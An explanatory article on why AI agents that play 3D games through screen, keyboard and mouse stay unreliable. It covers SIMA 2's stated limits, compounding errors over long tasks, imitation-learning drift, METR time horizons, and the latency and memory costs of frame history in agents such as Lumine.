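# Reliability limits of AI agents that act through a screen, keyboard and mouse: long tasks, short memory, imprecise control and 3D vision

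## How an agent acts through a screen, keyboard and mouse

A screen-and-keyboard agent is an AI system that receives images of a computer screen and acts only by pressing keys and by moving and clicking a mouse. Developers most often build and test such agents in 3D video games, and sometimes on ordinary desktop software. One such agent is SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind built in 2025 on its Gemini language-and-vision models. It is the running example here because its developers described its inputs and outputs in some detail and ended their paper with a short list of what it still did badly.

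### The loop

Software captures the game's current screen image, or frame. The agent's model receives this frame, an instruction such as "chop down a tree", and some record of what came before. It then produces the next inputs, such as holding the W key, moving the mouse left or clicking. The game receives these as if they came from a real keyboard and mouse. The character moves, the picture changes, and the cycle repeats with a new frame. The agent has no other connection to the game, so if a key press has no effect, it can find out only from a later frame.

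Latency is the time between seeing a frame and carrying out the action chosen from it. In a turn-based setting, the world pauses while the model computes, so a slow model only takes longer. In a real-time setting, the world keeps moving, so an action that was right for the frame that prompted it can be wrong by the time it is carried out. Most research environments pause for the agent. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024), which describes SIMA 2's predecessor, points out that commercial games do not.

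The agent described in *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) periodically receives the latest frame as a colour image at 720p, an ordinary high-definition video size. It adds the frame to a history that also holds the user's earlier messages and the agent's own earlier reasoning and replies. The history must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text and images a model can take into account at once.

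SIMA 2 acts through 96 keyboard keys, mouse clicks, and mouse movements in fixed steps. The movements are relative, so the agent specifies how far to shift the mouse horizontally and vertically from its current position rather than a point on the screen. The underlying Gemini model produces text, so it writes its actions in a set format that a simple program converts into key presses and mouse movements. The agent sends them in action chunks, which are short series of inputs chosen at once and carried out without checking the screen again. The model can also write a reply to the user or private reasoning in the same stream of text, and it determines at each step which of these to produce.

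Researchers use the term low-level control for the exact choice and timing of key presses, clicks and mouse movements, as opposed to the decision about what to do next. An agent may correctly decide to open a chest and still click beside it.

### Why developers choose this interface

A running game holds far more information than it displays, such as the exact coordinates of every tree and enemy. Privileged state is information read from inside the software that a person at the screen would not have. SIMA 2 receives no privileged state, but other agents do. For example, Buddy, the game-testing agent in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026), works mainly from privileged state and requests a screenshot only when it needs one.

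The main reason for building agents that use a screen, keyboard and mouse instead of special access to the software is generality. Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024), which announced the first SIMA, stresses that the agent needs neither a game's source code nor a special programming interface, and so could work in any virtual environment. Abi Raad and colleagues add that an agent with a person's inputs and outputs could in principle achieve anything a person could, and that it can learn by directly imitating recordings of people. The same controls also work across games without redesign.

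Acting through a screen, keyboard and mouse makes even simple tasks difficult. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) calculated the odds of collecting one wooden log by chance in the block-building game Minecraft. At 20 frames a second, a player already facing a tree must hold the attack for 60 consecutive steps. An agent with a 50% chance of attacking at each step would manage this about once in a billion billion tries. Earlier Minecraft researchers had avoided the problem by lowering the frame rate and bundling such sequences into a single command. In comments on SIMA 2 in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, an associate professor at New York University, called playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode".

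Developers can score an agent using program state that they hide from it. *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a set of Minecraft tests, uses a separate checking program that reads the player's inventory and position from inside the game, while the agent sees only the screen.

The SIMA papers describe these agents as "embodied", which the SIMA Team define as being able to go beyond perceiving an environment, to take meaningful actions that change it, and to learn from the consequences. This definition doesn't require a physical body. A model that only answers questions about a photograph doesn't meet it, because its answers don't change the photograph. An agent in a game controls a character with a position and a viewpoint, so it has to turn the camera to see what is behind the character and deal with the consequences if the character walks off a cliff. The developers hope that skills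 learned this way will eventually transfer to robots.

### Trained agents and general models

SIMA 2 is a vision-language-action model, which reads images and text and outputs actions as well as words. The SIMA Team began with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Gemini that they chose over the more capable Gemini Pro for its lower latency. They trained it further on recordings of people playing games, with the keys and mouse movements for each step, and mixed in ordinary Gemini training data to preserve its general abilities. Human gameplay contains no written reasoning, so they had Gemini Pro add reasoning and dialogue to a smaller set of recordings. Finally, the agent practised on tasks whose outcome a program could check, and received a reward when it succeeded.

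The alternative is to use a general language-and-vision model, commercial or open, with no special training on gameplay. The model runs in a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and checks. Xie and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT-6-astra in Codex, two harnesses best known for programming work. In their main setting, the model calls one tool to get a screenshot and another to hold keys, move the camera or click for up to 400 game ticks, which is 20 seconds at Minecraft's normal speed. Between calls, the harness releases all keys and sends no new frames, but the game world keeps running.

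A comparison by the SIMA Team in its ten training environments shows how much gameplay training matters. Without it, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the tasks and Gemini Pro on 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. The team concluded that training on language and images alone did not produce competent action in such worlds. This finding concerns the Gemini models of 2025 and may not hold for later general models. Gameplay training also lowered scores on other tests. In relative terms, SIMA 2 scored about 15% lower than the original Gemini model on competition mathematics and almost 20% lower on a set of hard science questions.

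*Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* acknowledges that a specially trained agent has the advantage in fast combat, where timing matters, but a developer can assemble an agent like Buddy from existing parts, even for an unreleased game. The two approaches can also be combined. The SIMA Team used Gemini Pro to direct SIMA 2. Every so many steps, the larger model reviewed the recent video, issued an instruction in plain language, and wrote a summary to use at its next call. This way of replacing old material in the context window with a shorter summary is called compaction.

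### From Minecraft to many games

In 2022 Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained an agent to play Minecraft using the many videos of the game online, which show the screen but not the player's inputs. They first hired people to play while software recorded their inputs, and used just under 2,000 hours of this to train a model that infers key presses and mouse movements from video. That model then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and the agent learned to imitate the result. It played with mouse and keyboard at 20 frames a second and could even drag items between slots in a menu, but it could not be given instructions. The first SIMA, in 2024, followed written instructions across a range of commercial games and research environments. Its tasks were short, such as "climb the ladder", and mostly took about ten seconds or less. It predicted its actions eight at a time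 and could not produce text. SIMA 2, released in November 2025, had a Gemini model at its core and could talk with the user, reason in words and break a larger goal into steps. Its developers also tested it in held-out environments, which are games and worlds they had kept out of its training, including the Viking survival game ASKA.

### The four limits as SIMA 2's developers stated them

In the discussion that closes their paper, the SIMA Team name four things that remained difficult.

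One reliability limit concerns "very long-horizon, complex tasks" that need extensive multi-step reasoning and goal verification. A long-horizon task has many dependent steps, so early mistakes affect later ones. Goal verification is the agent's own check on whether a step, or the whole task, has succeeded. For example, an agent building a camp must gather wood and stone, make a tool, find the right menu entry and place the building on suitable ground. If it stops gathering too soon, it may not discover the mistake until it reaches the menu several minutes later, and it then has to work out which earlier step went wrong. Goal verification also involves knowing when to stop, and some of SIMA 2's tests limit how many actions the agent may perform after the task is complete.

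SIMA 2 kept only a short record of its interactions, because a larger context window would have slowed its responses. In one of the paper's demonstrations, a user opens with "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you" and then gives a series of ordinary commands. SIMA 2 alone generally based its behaviour on the latest instruction. The developers got the demonstration to work by adding Gemini Pro, which kept the opening rule in a running summary.

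The developers use **precise control** to mean executing exact, low-level actions by keyboard and mouse. In the Viking survival game Valheim, hunting a deer usually means crouching, approaching from downwind and striking quickly. If the deer bolts, the chase takes split-second decisions and some luck. An agent can know these steps and still fail to execute them accurately enough to hit the deer.

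The agent has to understand complex 3D scenes from a flat screen. It must infer how far away a ledge is, or whether the brown shape behind a rock is a log or an animal. Familiar objects also look different from game to game. The first SIMA had seen campfires in training but still struggled to find one in the game ASKA. SIMA 2 described a distant shape as possibly a campfire, went over to check, and found that it was one.

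Google DeepMind's public announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), repeats the list of four limits in nearly the same words. Both versions present control and scene understanding as open problems for the whole field. Neither version measures or ranks the limits. The four are not independent, since a missed click and a misjudged distance can produce the same failure on screen.

This list comes from the developers and dates from 2025, and the evidence has changed since then. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) reports that a trained agent completed the main storylines of full-length commercial games, and the paper no longer treats low-level control as the main bottleneck. Xie and colleagues still count control as a bottleneck for general models in real-time Minecraft, along with visual perception and long-term memory.

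### Reliability and capability

Some of the apparent conflict between such findings comes from confusing capability, which is whether an agent has ever succeeded at a task, with reliability, which is how often it succeeds. One recorded success is enough to show capability, but measuring reliability takes repeated attempts under the same conditions.

An agent can be capable of a task but unreliable at it. In 2022, Baker and colleagues gave a Minecraft agent ten minutes in a fresh world to make a diamond pickaxe, which requires a chain of intermediate items: logs, planks, a crafting table, wooden and stone tools, a furnace, iron, and then diamonds from deep underground. The agent made the iron pickaxe in over 80% of its attempts and collected diamonds in almost 20%. As far as the researchers knew, it was the first computer agent to make a diamond pickaxe, but it did so in only 2.5% of its attempts.

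Looking only at successes can hide a low success rate. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 2.5%, an agent has about a 92% chance of making at least one diamond pickaxe in a hundred attempts, and one success is enough for a video. A user with time for only one attempt still faces a 97.5% chance of failure.

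Success rates also depend on the time limit and the standard of success. Proficient Minecraft players given the same goal and the same ten minutes made the diamond pickaxe in only 12% of episodes and the iron one in 57%, so the agent was well behind them on the diamond pickaxe and ahead on the iron one. The task usually takes a proficient player more than twenty minutes. For the first SIMA, Abi Raad and colleagues told their human judges to fail any attempt in which the agent did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task. A more lenient judge would have recorded a higher success rate for the same play.

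## What theory says about errors over long tasks

An agent that gets almost every step right can still fail a long task, because each extra step is another chance to go wrong. Simple arithmetic shows how quickly the risk grows, but it relies on assumptions that hold only roughly for real agents. Much of the research on long tasks is about where those assumptions fail.

### Multiplying small error rates

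The simplest model treats a task as *n* steps, each of which succeeds with probability *p*. It assumes that the steps are independent and that a single failed step fails the whole task. The chance of completing the task is then *p*^*n*. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about 0.004% of the time, or once in 23,000 attempts.

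Solving the formula for the number of steps gives the longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate *s*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this the horizon length and derive it as roughly ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). For a 50% success rate, the horizon is about 7 steps when *p* is 90%, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon about ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that tests of short tasks can give a false impression that progress is slowing.

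The model does not define the size of a step. A Minecraft agent that acts 20 times a second makes 12,000 choices in ten minutes, and most of its mistakes are harmless. A mouse movement that overshoots a tree delays the agent by a fraction of a second. The formula is useful only if a step is something whose failure would matter, such as gathering enough wood or opening the right menu. One researcher might divide the same task into five such steps and another into fifty, and each would need a different value of *p*.

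### Noticing and repairing errors

An agent that repairs its mistakes can do much better than *p*^*n*. Let *e* be the failure rate per step, and let *r* be the share of errors that the agent repairs before they do lasting damage. The effective failure rate falls from *e* to *e*(1 − *r*), and the chance of completing the task becomes (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*n*. If *e* is 1% and *r* is 90%, only one step in a thousand goes permanently wrong, and the chance of completing a 1,000-step task is about 37%. Preventing 90% of errors would have the same effect.

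To repair an error, the agent has to notice it and then fix it, so *r* is the share of errors it notices multiplied by the share of those it can fix. An agent that could fix anything but noticed only half of its errors would complete the 1,000-step task less than 1% of the time. Goal verification raises the share it notices. For example, an agent gathering wood can open its inventory and count the logs before it walks back to camp. Without this check, every later step starts from the uncaught error. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (openJiuwen Team, 2026) makes the same point about desktop software.

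The timing of checks also matters. Suppose an agent with a 99% success rate per step checks its work only at the end of a 1,000-step task and starts again if anything is wrong. It would need about 23,000 attempts on average. If it instead checks after every ten steps and can return to the start of those ten, each block succeeds about 90% of the time. It then needs about 1,106 steps on average, about a tenth more than a perfect run. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle to desktop tasks. Its agent records a requirement as met only after a separate verifier has found evidence for it, regardless of the agent's own confidence that it has finished.

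This calculation assumes that the check is always right and that the agent can always go back. But a false alarm makes the agent repeat finished work, and some errors cannot be undone, as in the LiveCraft runs where one death ruins the rest of the attempt.

### Drift in imitation learning

Agents that learn by copying people can also fail gradually. In imitation learning, developers train a policy, a rule for choosing an action from what the agent observes, to reproduce a teacher's choices. A skilled player on a cliff path stays near the middle, so recordings of their play contain few frames from the edge. If the agent steers slightly toward the edge, it sees a view that the teacher rarely saw. It has few examples of what to do there, so it's more likely to choose badly again and move even closer to the edge.

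Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived an upper limit on how many mistakes to expect from a policy that copies a teacher. If the policy makes a mistake with probability *ε* at each step in the situations that the teacher visits, and the task lasts *T* steps, the chance that it makes any mistake during the task is at most *Tε*. After its first mistake, it may be in unfamiliar situations and get every remaining step wrong, which adds at most *T* mistakes. Multiplying the two gives at most *T*²*ε* expected mistakes.

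If the agent instead returned to familiar situations after each mistake, the expected number of mistakes would be only *Tε*. With an error rate of 0.1% and a task of 100 steps, that is 0.1 mistakes, compared with a limit of 10 for an agent that drifts. Doubling the task's length doubles the expected number for the agent that recovers and quadruples the limit for the one that drifts. The limit is a worst case, and an actual agent may do much better.

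One remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Developers first train a policy on the teacher's recordings and let it act. They then ask the teacher for the right action in each situation the policy reached, add these answers to the training data, and train again. After several rounds, the data include examples of how to recover from mistakes. In theory, this can reduce the growth in mistakes from quadratic to roughly linear. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), which introduced DAgger, tested it on two games using features of the screen image. The policy learned to steer in the 3D racing game Super Tux Kart from a human expert, and to play Super Mario Bros. from a near-optimal planning program. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on both games.

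DAgger requires a teacher who can respond to new situations, which a collection of online gameplay videos, like the one Baker and colleagues used for Minecraft, cannot do. Like DAgger, practice with rewards, the last stage of SIMA 2's training, puts an agent in situations created by its own mistakes. It requires a reliable way to score the result instead of a teacher's answers.

Foster, Block and Misra replied in 2024 that quadratic growth isn't inevitable, even when an agent learns only from recordings. They analysed training with logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the action the teacher took. If the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation and the policy uses the same rule throughout the task, the guaranteed shortfall grows at most linearly with task length. If the task also has a fixed maximum score, such as one point for success,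 the guarantee need not get worse with length. Both results require that the type of policy being trained can represent the teacher's behaviour. The older limit still holds if you know only the average error rate per step, but that rate leaves out information about how the policy was trained.

### Planning and execution

An agent can fail a long task through bad planning or bad execution. Sinha and colleagues define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. An agent that sets out to build a camp without realising that it needs stone has failed at planning. If it knows that it needs ten stones but loses count and leaves with eight, it has failed at execution. For a screen-and-keyboard agent, execution includes low-level control, so clicking beside the right menu entry is also an execution failure.

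A badly aimed click may land correctly on the next attempt, but an agent that repeats a wrong plan will keep failing. More accurate clicking would not help the desktop agents described by the openJiuwen Team, which begin with false beliefs about which features an application has or whether a file exists.

Sinha and colleagues argue that researchers have sometimes mistaken poor execution for an inability to reason. In earlier experiments, models failed on longer puzzles even after following the correct plan for many steps. To study execution alone, the team gave models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, it was given one word and had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total.

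The experiments covered seven open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3 families. In the main experiment, the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the smallest in each family were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. Under the simple formula, a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have about a 50% chance of getting through 69 turns. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no knowledge beyond the dictionary.

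### Errors that lead to more errors

The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so *p* was not constant. Two possible causes were the growing length of the context and the model's own mistakes in it. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with a completely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose.

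The paper calls this second effect self-conditioning. It suggests that language models learn to produce a likely continuation of the text before them, so after a long series of wrong answers, another wrong answer becomes more likely. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but even they became less accurate as errors accumulated.

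Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided the problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in their history was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could perform in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Results varied widely even among reasoning models from 2025, with GPT-5 managing 2,176, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

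A model also kept an accurate total for longer when the researchers removed its old mistakes from view by showing it only its most recent turns. This works for a running total because the latest total is all the model needs from earlier turns. It would not work in the SIMA 2 demonstration where the user's first message reverses the meaning of all later commands.

Asking the models to check their own work was less successful. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. In the recovery model, a check is another step that can fail, so adding one doesn't guarantee a high *r*.

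The running-total task is artificial, so Sinha and colleagues also examined failed attempts at more realistic tasks, using other researchers' annotations. They estimated that something like self-conditioning was involved in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shopping site) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These figures depend on subjective judgements about which steps were mistakes.

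Self-conditioning can't affect the result in the strict *p*^*n* model, because the first error ends the task. It matters for agents that can continue after a mistake, because an error they fail to correct may also raise their error rate on later steps.

### Half-lives and time horizons

Researchers can also measure a task by how long a person needs to complete it, which avoids counting steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does this. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human expert time, at which a fitted curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster, and the figure does not mean that it can run unattended for two hours.

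Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant hazard rate could explain METR's data. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent that has not yet failed will fail in the next moment. If it is constant, the chance of success declines with task length like radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 50% becomes 25%. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth.

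This is the *p*^*n* model with human time in place of steps. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. METR's human testers did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, which would imply a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at correcting mistakes, although Ord noted that combining testers of different ability could produce the same pattern.

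In January, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change over time. The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*), where *λ* sets the overall time scale. The hazard is constant when *k* equals 1, falls when *k* is below 1 and rises when *k* is above 1. Hamilton estimated *k* at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In February, Ord accepted this analysis and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

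The choice of curve matters most when a user needs high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of almost nine minutes, while a *k* of 0.6 gives about half a minute. The Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, but according to Ord the Weibull's 99% horizon is about one twentieth as long as the logistic's. Ord concluded that such horizons are "deeply uncertain".

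The hazard in this kind of data can also fall without agents becoming more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant failure rate of 1% per minute and the other half 10% per minute. The average rate at the start is 5.5%. After 30 minutes, most attempts at the harder tasks have failed, and the average rate among the remaining attempts is about 1.5%. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

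Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that, in general, a fitted *k* below 1 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Zhao also tested another assumption behind these curves, that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task with the same steps. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao asked for either a certain number of steps or twice as many. In all four, the models were less accurate on the shared first steps when the task was longer. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect. The task was artificial, but the results show that a step's success rate can depend on the length of the whole task.

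Attempts at the same task aren't independent either. According to METR's page, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, six runs of the same task would all have succeeded only about 1.6% of the time.

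### Current time horizons

In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's update also included tasks that depend more on judgement, and models did worse on these, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

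The trend is better established than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying the human time by a given factor also doesn't always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

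METR measured its horizons mostly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, so a horizon of one working week does not mean that an agent can play a 3D game reliably for a week. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across types of valuable work. A programming agent can usually run its code again and read an error message, and the code does not change while the agent thinks. In a real-time game, an agent may have to recognise a mistake from a few frames while an enemy is attacking.

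### Applying the models to a particular agent

These formulas can't supply a particular agent's error rate or repair rate in a particular game. Someone has to measure both, and an average success rate is not enough to work them out. For example, two agents could each complete 37% of a set of 100-step tasks for different reasons. One makes random errors on 1% of its steps. The other makes no random errors but cannot use a menu that 63% of the tasks require. With three attempts at each task, the first agent would succeed at least once on about 75% of the tasks, while the second would stay at 37%. To tell them apart, a developer would need to run the same tasks several times and record the step at which each attempt failed.

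The formulas also leave out the time it takes to fix mistakes. In Baker and colleagues' ten-minute Minecraft test, an agent that noticed and fixed every mistake could still have run out of time before finding a diamond.

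## Why longer memory slows an agent down

An agent can repair an old mistake only if it still has some record of what it did. Keeping more of the past in the context window preserves that record, but the model needs more time and graphics memory to process the longer context. In a real-time game, the extra time makes the agent act late.

### What each frame costs

Models process text and images in small units called tokens. An image encoder turns each frame into a set of tokens, and a sharper picture produces more of them. The length of an agent's visual memory follows from simple division:

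seconds remembered = context tokens / (tokens per frame × frames per second)

Suppose a context window holds 32,000 tokens of images, each frame takes 250 tokens, and the agent receives 5 frames a second. The window would cover about 26 seconds. An hour at the same rate would need 4.5 million tokens.

A developer can make the memory cover more time by shrinking the frames or sending fewer of them. Shrinking the frames blurs menu text and distant objects. At one frame a second, the window in the example would hold about two minutes, but an enemy's attack could begin and end between frames.

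Frames in a working agent can take far more than 250 tokens each. *Lumine* (2025), from ByteDance's research group Seed, describes an agent of the same name that plays the open-world game Genshin Impact. Each of its 720p frames takes about 1,196 tokens, so at the agent's 5 frames a second, 32,000 tokens would hold little more than 5 seconds. The team chose 720p to balance readable on-screen text against the amount of computation, and 5 frames a second because people take roughly 200 to 250 milliseconds to react to something they see.

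Before producing an output, the model compares each new token with the tokens already in the context, a calculation called attention. If the software repeated this for the whole context at every step, doubling the context would roughly quadruple the attention work. Developers avoid most of the repetition with a key-value cache, which keeps intermediate results for old tokens in graphics memory, so the attention work for each new frame grows only in proportion to the length of the context.

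The cache takes up graphics memory instead. If a model has 28 layers and stores 1,024 two-byte numbers per layer for each token, a frame of 1,200 tokens fills about 69 megabytes. At 5 frames a second, one minute fills more than 20 gigabytes. That is more than most consumer graphics cards have, and a game running on the same card needs memory too.

Some newer models reduce this overhead by using the whole context in only a few layers. Xiaomi's *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (2026) describes a 70-layer model in which 60 layers compare each token only with its recent neighbours. This cuts the cache to about a seventh of its usual size. The other ten layers still store data for every token, so the cache still grows with the context, but more slowly.

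Delays matter more in a fast-moving world. A character running at 5 metres a second covers one metre during a 0.2-second delay and ten metres during a 2-second delay, which may take it past the bridge it was heading for. When the Seed team tested general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Genshin Impact, some responses took 30 seconds, so the team paused the game while the models computed. An agent that plays without pauses has a fixed time for each decision, so it can use only as much memory as it can process in that time.

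### Lumine's four seconds

Lumine receives a new frame every 200 milliseconds. Its context begins with standing instructions and its latest written reasoning, followed by up to 20 recent frames and the actions it took after each. That amounts to four seconds of play and about 24,000 tokens. Once there are 20 frames, each new one replaces the oldest. Whenever the agent writes new reasoning, the software discards all the frames and starts collecting again, so the latest reasoning alone serves as the agent's long-term memory.

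Even with this short history, the agent was too slow at first. The Seed team reduced latency by a factor of 25.3, measured with all 20 frames in the context. They reused the cache, split the model across four data-centre graphics processors, switched to less precise 8-bit numbers, and had the software guess the predictable separators in the action text. The game computer also carries out the first key presses while the model is still generating the later ones.

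After these changes, the first input was ready in about 114 milliseconds on average. Encoding the new picture took 39 milliseconds, and running it through the language model took another 52. When the agent wrote a thought first, the average rose to 234 milliseconds and the character briefly stood idle. The team saw no noticeable effect on play because the agent wrote thoughts only occasionally.

Reusing the cache also meant that deleting an old frame's entries didn't fully remove its influence, because the frame had already affected the stored results for later frames. Lumine used a technique called StreamingLLM, which keeps the opening tokens and a moving window of recent ones without recalculating the rest. This saved time but made the agent worse at long tasks. Clearing all the frames at each new thought largely solved the problem, although it shortened the agent's memory further.

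### What a few seconds of history are worth

The Seed team compared versions of Lumine with and without a history of frames by having them play the first act of Genshin Impact's main storyline, which takes a person about an hour. Some versions could write reasoning, and others could only act. The team divided the act into five parts, and each version attempted each part three times in real time.

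| | One frame | Up to 20 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 1 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Actions and written reasoning | 8 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

Among the versions that could reason, adding history raised the success rate from 53% to 93%. Each version had only 15 attempts, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

Much of the benefit of a short history seems to come from the last fraction of a second, which helps the agent compensate for latency rather than remember the past. Lumine acts on images that are about 200 milliseconds old. If it moves the mouse towards a button, the next frame still shows the cursor in its old position, so an agent that sees only that frame moves the mouse again and overshoots. An agent with a record of its last action can allow for movement that is not yet visible. The same problem occurs when an agent turns the camera.

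On the team's 141 shorter tasks, such as collecting items and solving puzzles, success peaked with a history of 10 frames, or two seconds, and declined with longer histories. The team suggested that the training data might be responsible. They had filtered out 95% of idle and trivial actions, which left most segments shorter than 20 frames and gave the model little training on longer histories.

The 10-frame version did better than the single-frame version at collecting items and solving puzzles, but worse in combat. Versions with history lost track of objects less often, but they made more control errors, such as pressing a key late, and more often approached the wrong character when the right name was visible on the screen.

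An agent with only four seconds of frames can finish an hour-long mission in Genshin Impact partly because the game displays the current quest and a marker for the next destination. If the agent loses track of its goal, it can look it up. An hour of guided missions therefore demands less memory than an hour spent looking for an unmarked camp in Minecraft. The best version's only failure came after it fell off a platform on its way to a building. It did not write the thought that would have led it to open the quest guidance, and it wandered around the city until time ran out.

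### Fast and slow memory

An agent needs detailed information about the last few seconds, but it can often manage with a rough account of earlier events. *SIMA 2* follows this division by pairing Gemini Pro with a smaller, faster model. Gemini Pro's delay does less harm because an instruction such as "return to the camp" stays useful for longer than a mouse movement.

The arrangement still has weak points. If a monster appears just after Gemini Pro has reviewed the video, the small model has to respond with an outdated instruction. Gemini Pro's instructions are also the small model's only source of information about anything older than its own history. They were enough in the demonstration where the user reversed the meaning of all later commands, because that rule fits in one sentence. A route through a cave system would be much harder to convey in an instruction.

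Lumine 2 uses a single model with two memories, which Zou describes as a recent history of 24 seconds and an episodic history that covers several minutes. Its 128,000-token context window has to hold up to 120 frames and 15 earlier episodes of reasoning, according to Local Model Watch's *「Lumine2-GGUF」ゲーム操作特化型視覚言語モデル* (2026), a Japanese article based on the developers' model card. The original Lumine kept 20 frames and one thought.

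For 120 frames to fit, each can take at most about 1,070 tokens, slightly fewer than a frame takes in the original Lumine. At that size, five minutes of frames would take about 1.6 million tokens. Written reasoning can cover the same five minutes in far fewer tokens, but it leaves out anything the agent didn't write down.

SASH (Sliding-And-Sawtooth Hybrid) keeps both memories within their limits during long sessions. The name suggests that it combines two ways of discarding old material. A sliding window drops the oldest item whenever a new one arrives, so the length stays constant. A sawtooth lets the history grow to a limit and then cuts it back all at once, so a graph of its length looks like saw teeth. Occasional large cuts disturb the cache less often than constant small ones.

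*Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that SASH holds both memories in one context window and that the agent uses 14.1 gigabytes of graphics memory. Local Model Watch reports an average of 136 milliseconds per step with the game running on the same consumer graphics card. Lumine 2 also acts every 200 milliseconds, so this leaves some time to spare.

The underlying model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, makes this easier because only 8 of its 32 layers use full attention, and the cache grows with the context only in those layers. The other 24 use Gated DeltaNet, which merges everything the model has processed into a store of fixed size. Old details blend together in that store, so the model can't look them up individually.

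Lumine 2 has finished full-length commercial games with this design, but it still has recurring failures. Zou traces them to multimodal memory (memory that combines images and words) and in-context learning (learning from information in the context without further training).

### What a summary leaves out

The thoughts in Lumine's training data averaged 37 tokens and came about 3.2 seconds apart. At Lumine's settings, 3.2 seconds of frames take about 19,000 tokens, so each thought is roughly 500 times shorter than the images it replaces. Neighbouring frames look alike, so much of what the agent discards is repetition. But it has to choose what to write before it is clear which details it will need later.

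Places are especially hard to summarise. An agent that notes only "I passed a cave" cannot use the note to find its way back. A useful note would need to include a landmark and a direction, and the agent would have to recognise the landmark when approaching it from the other side.

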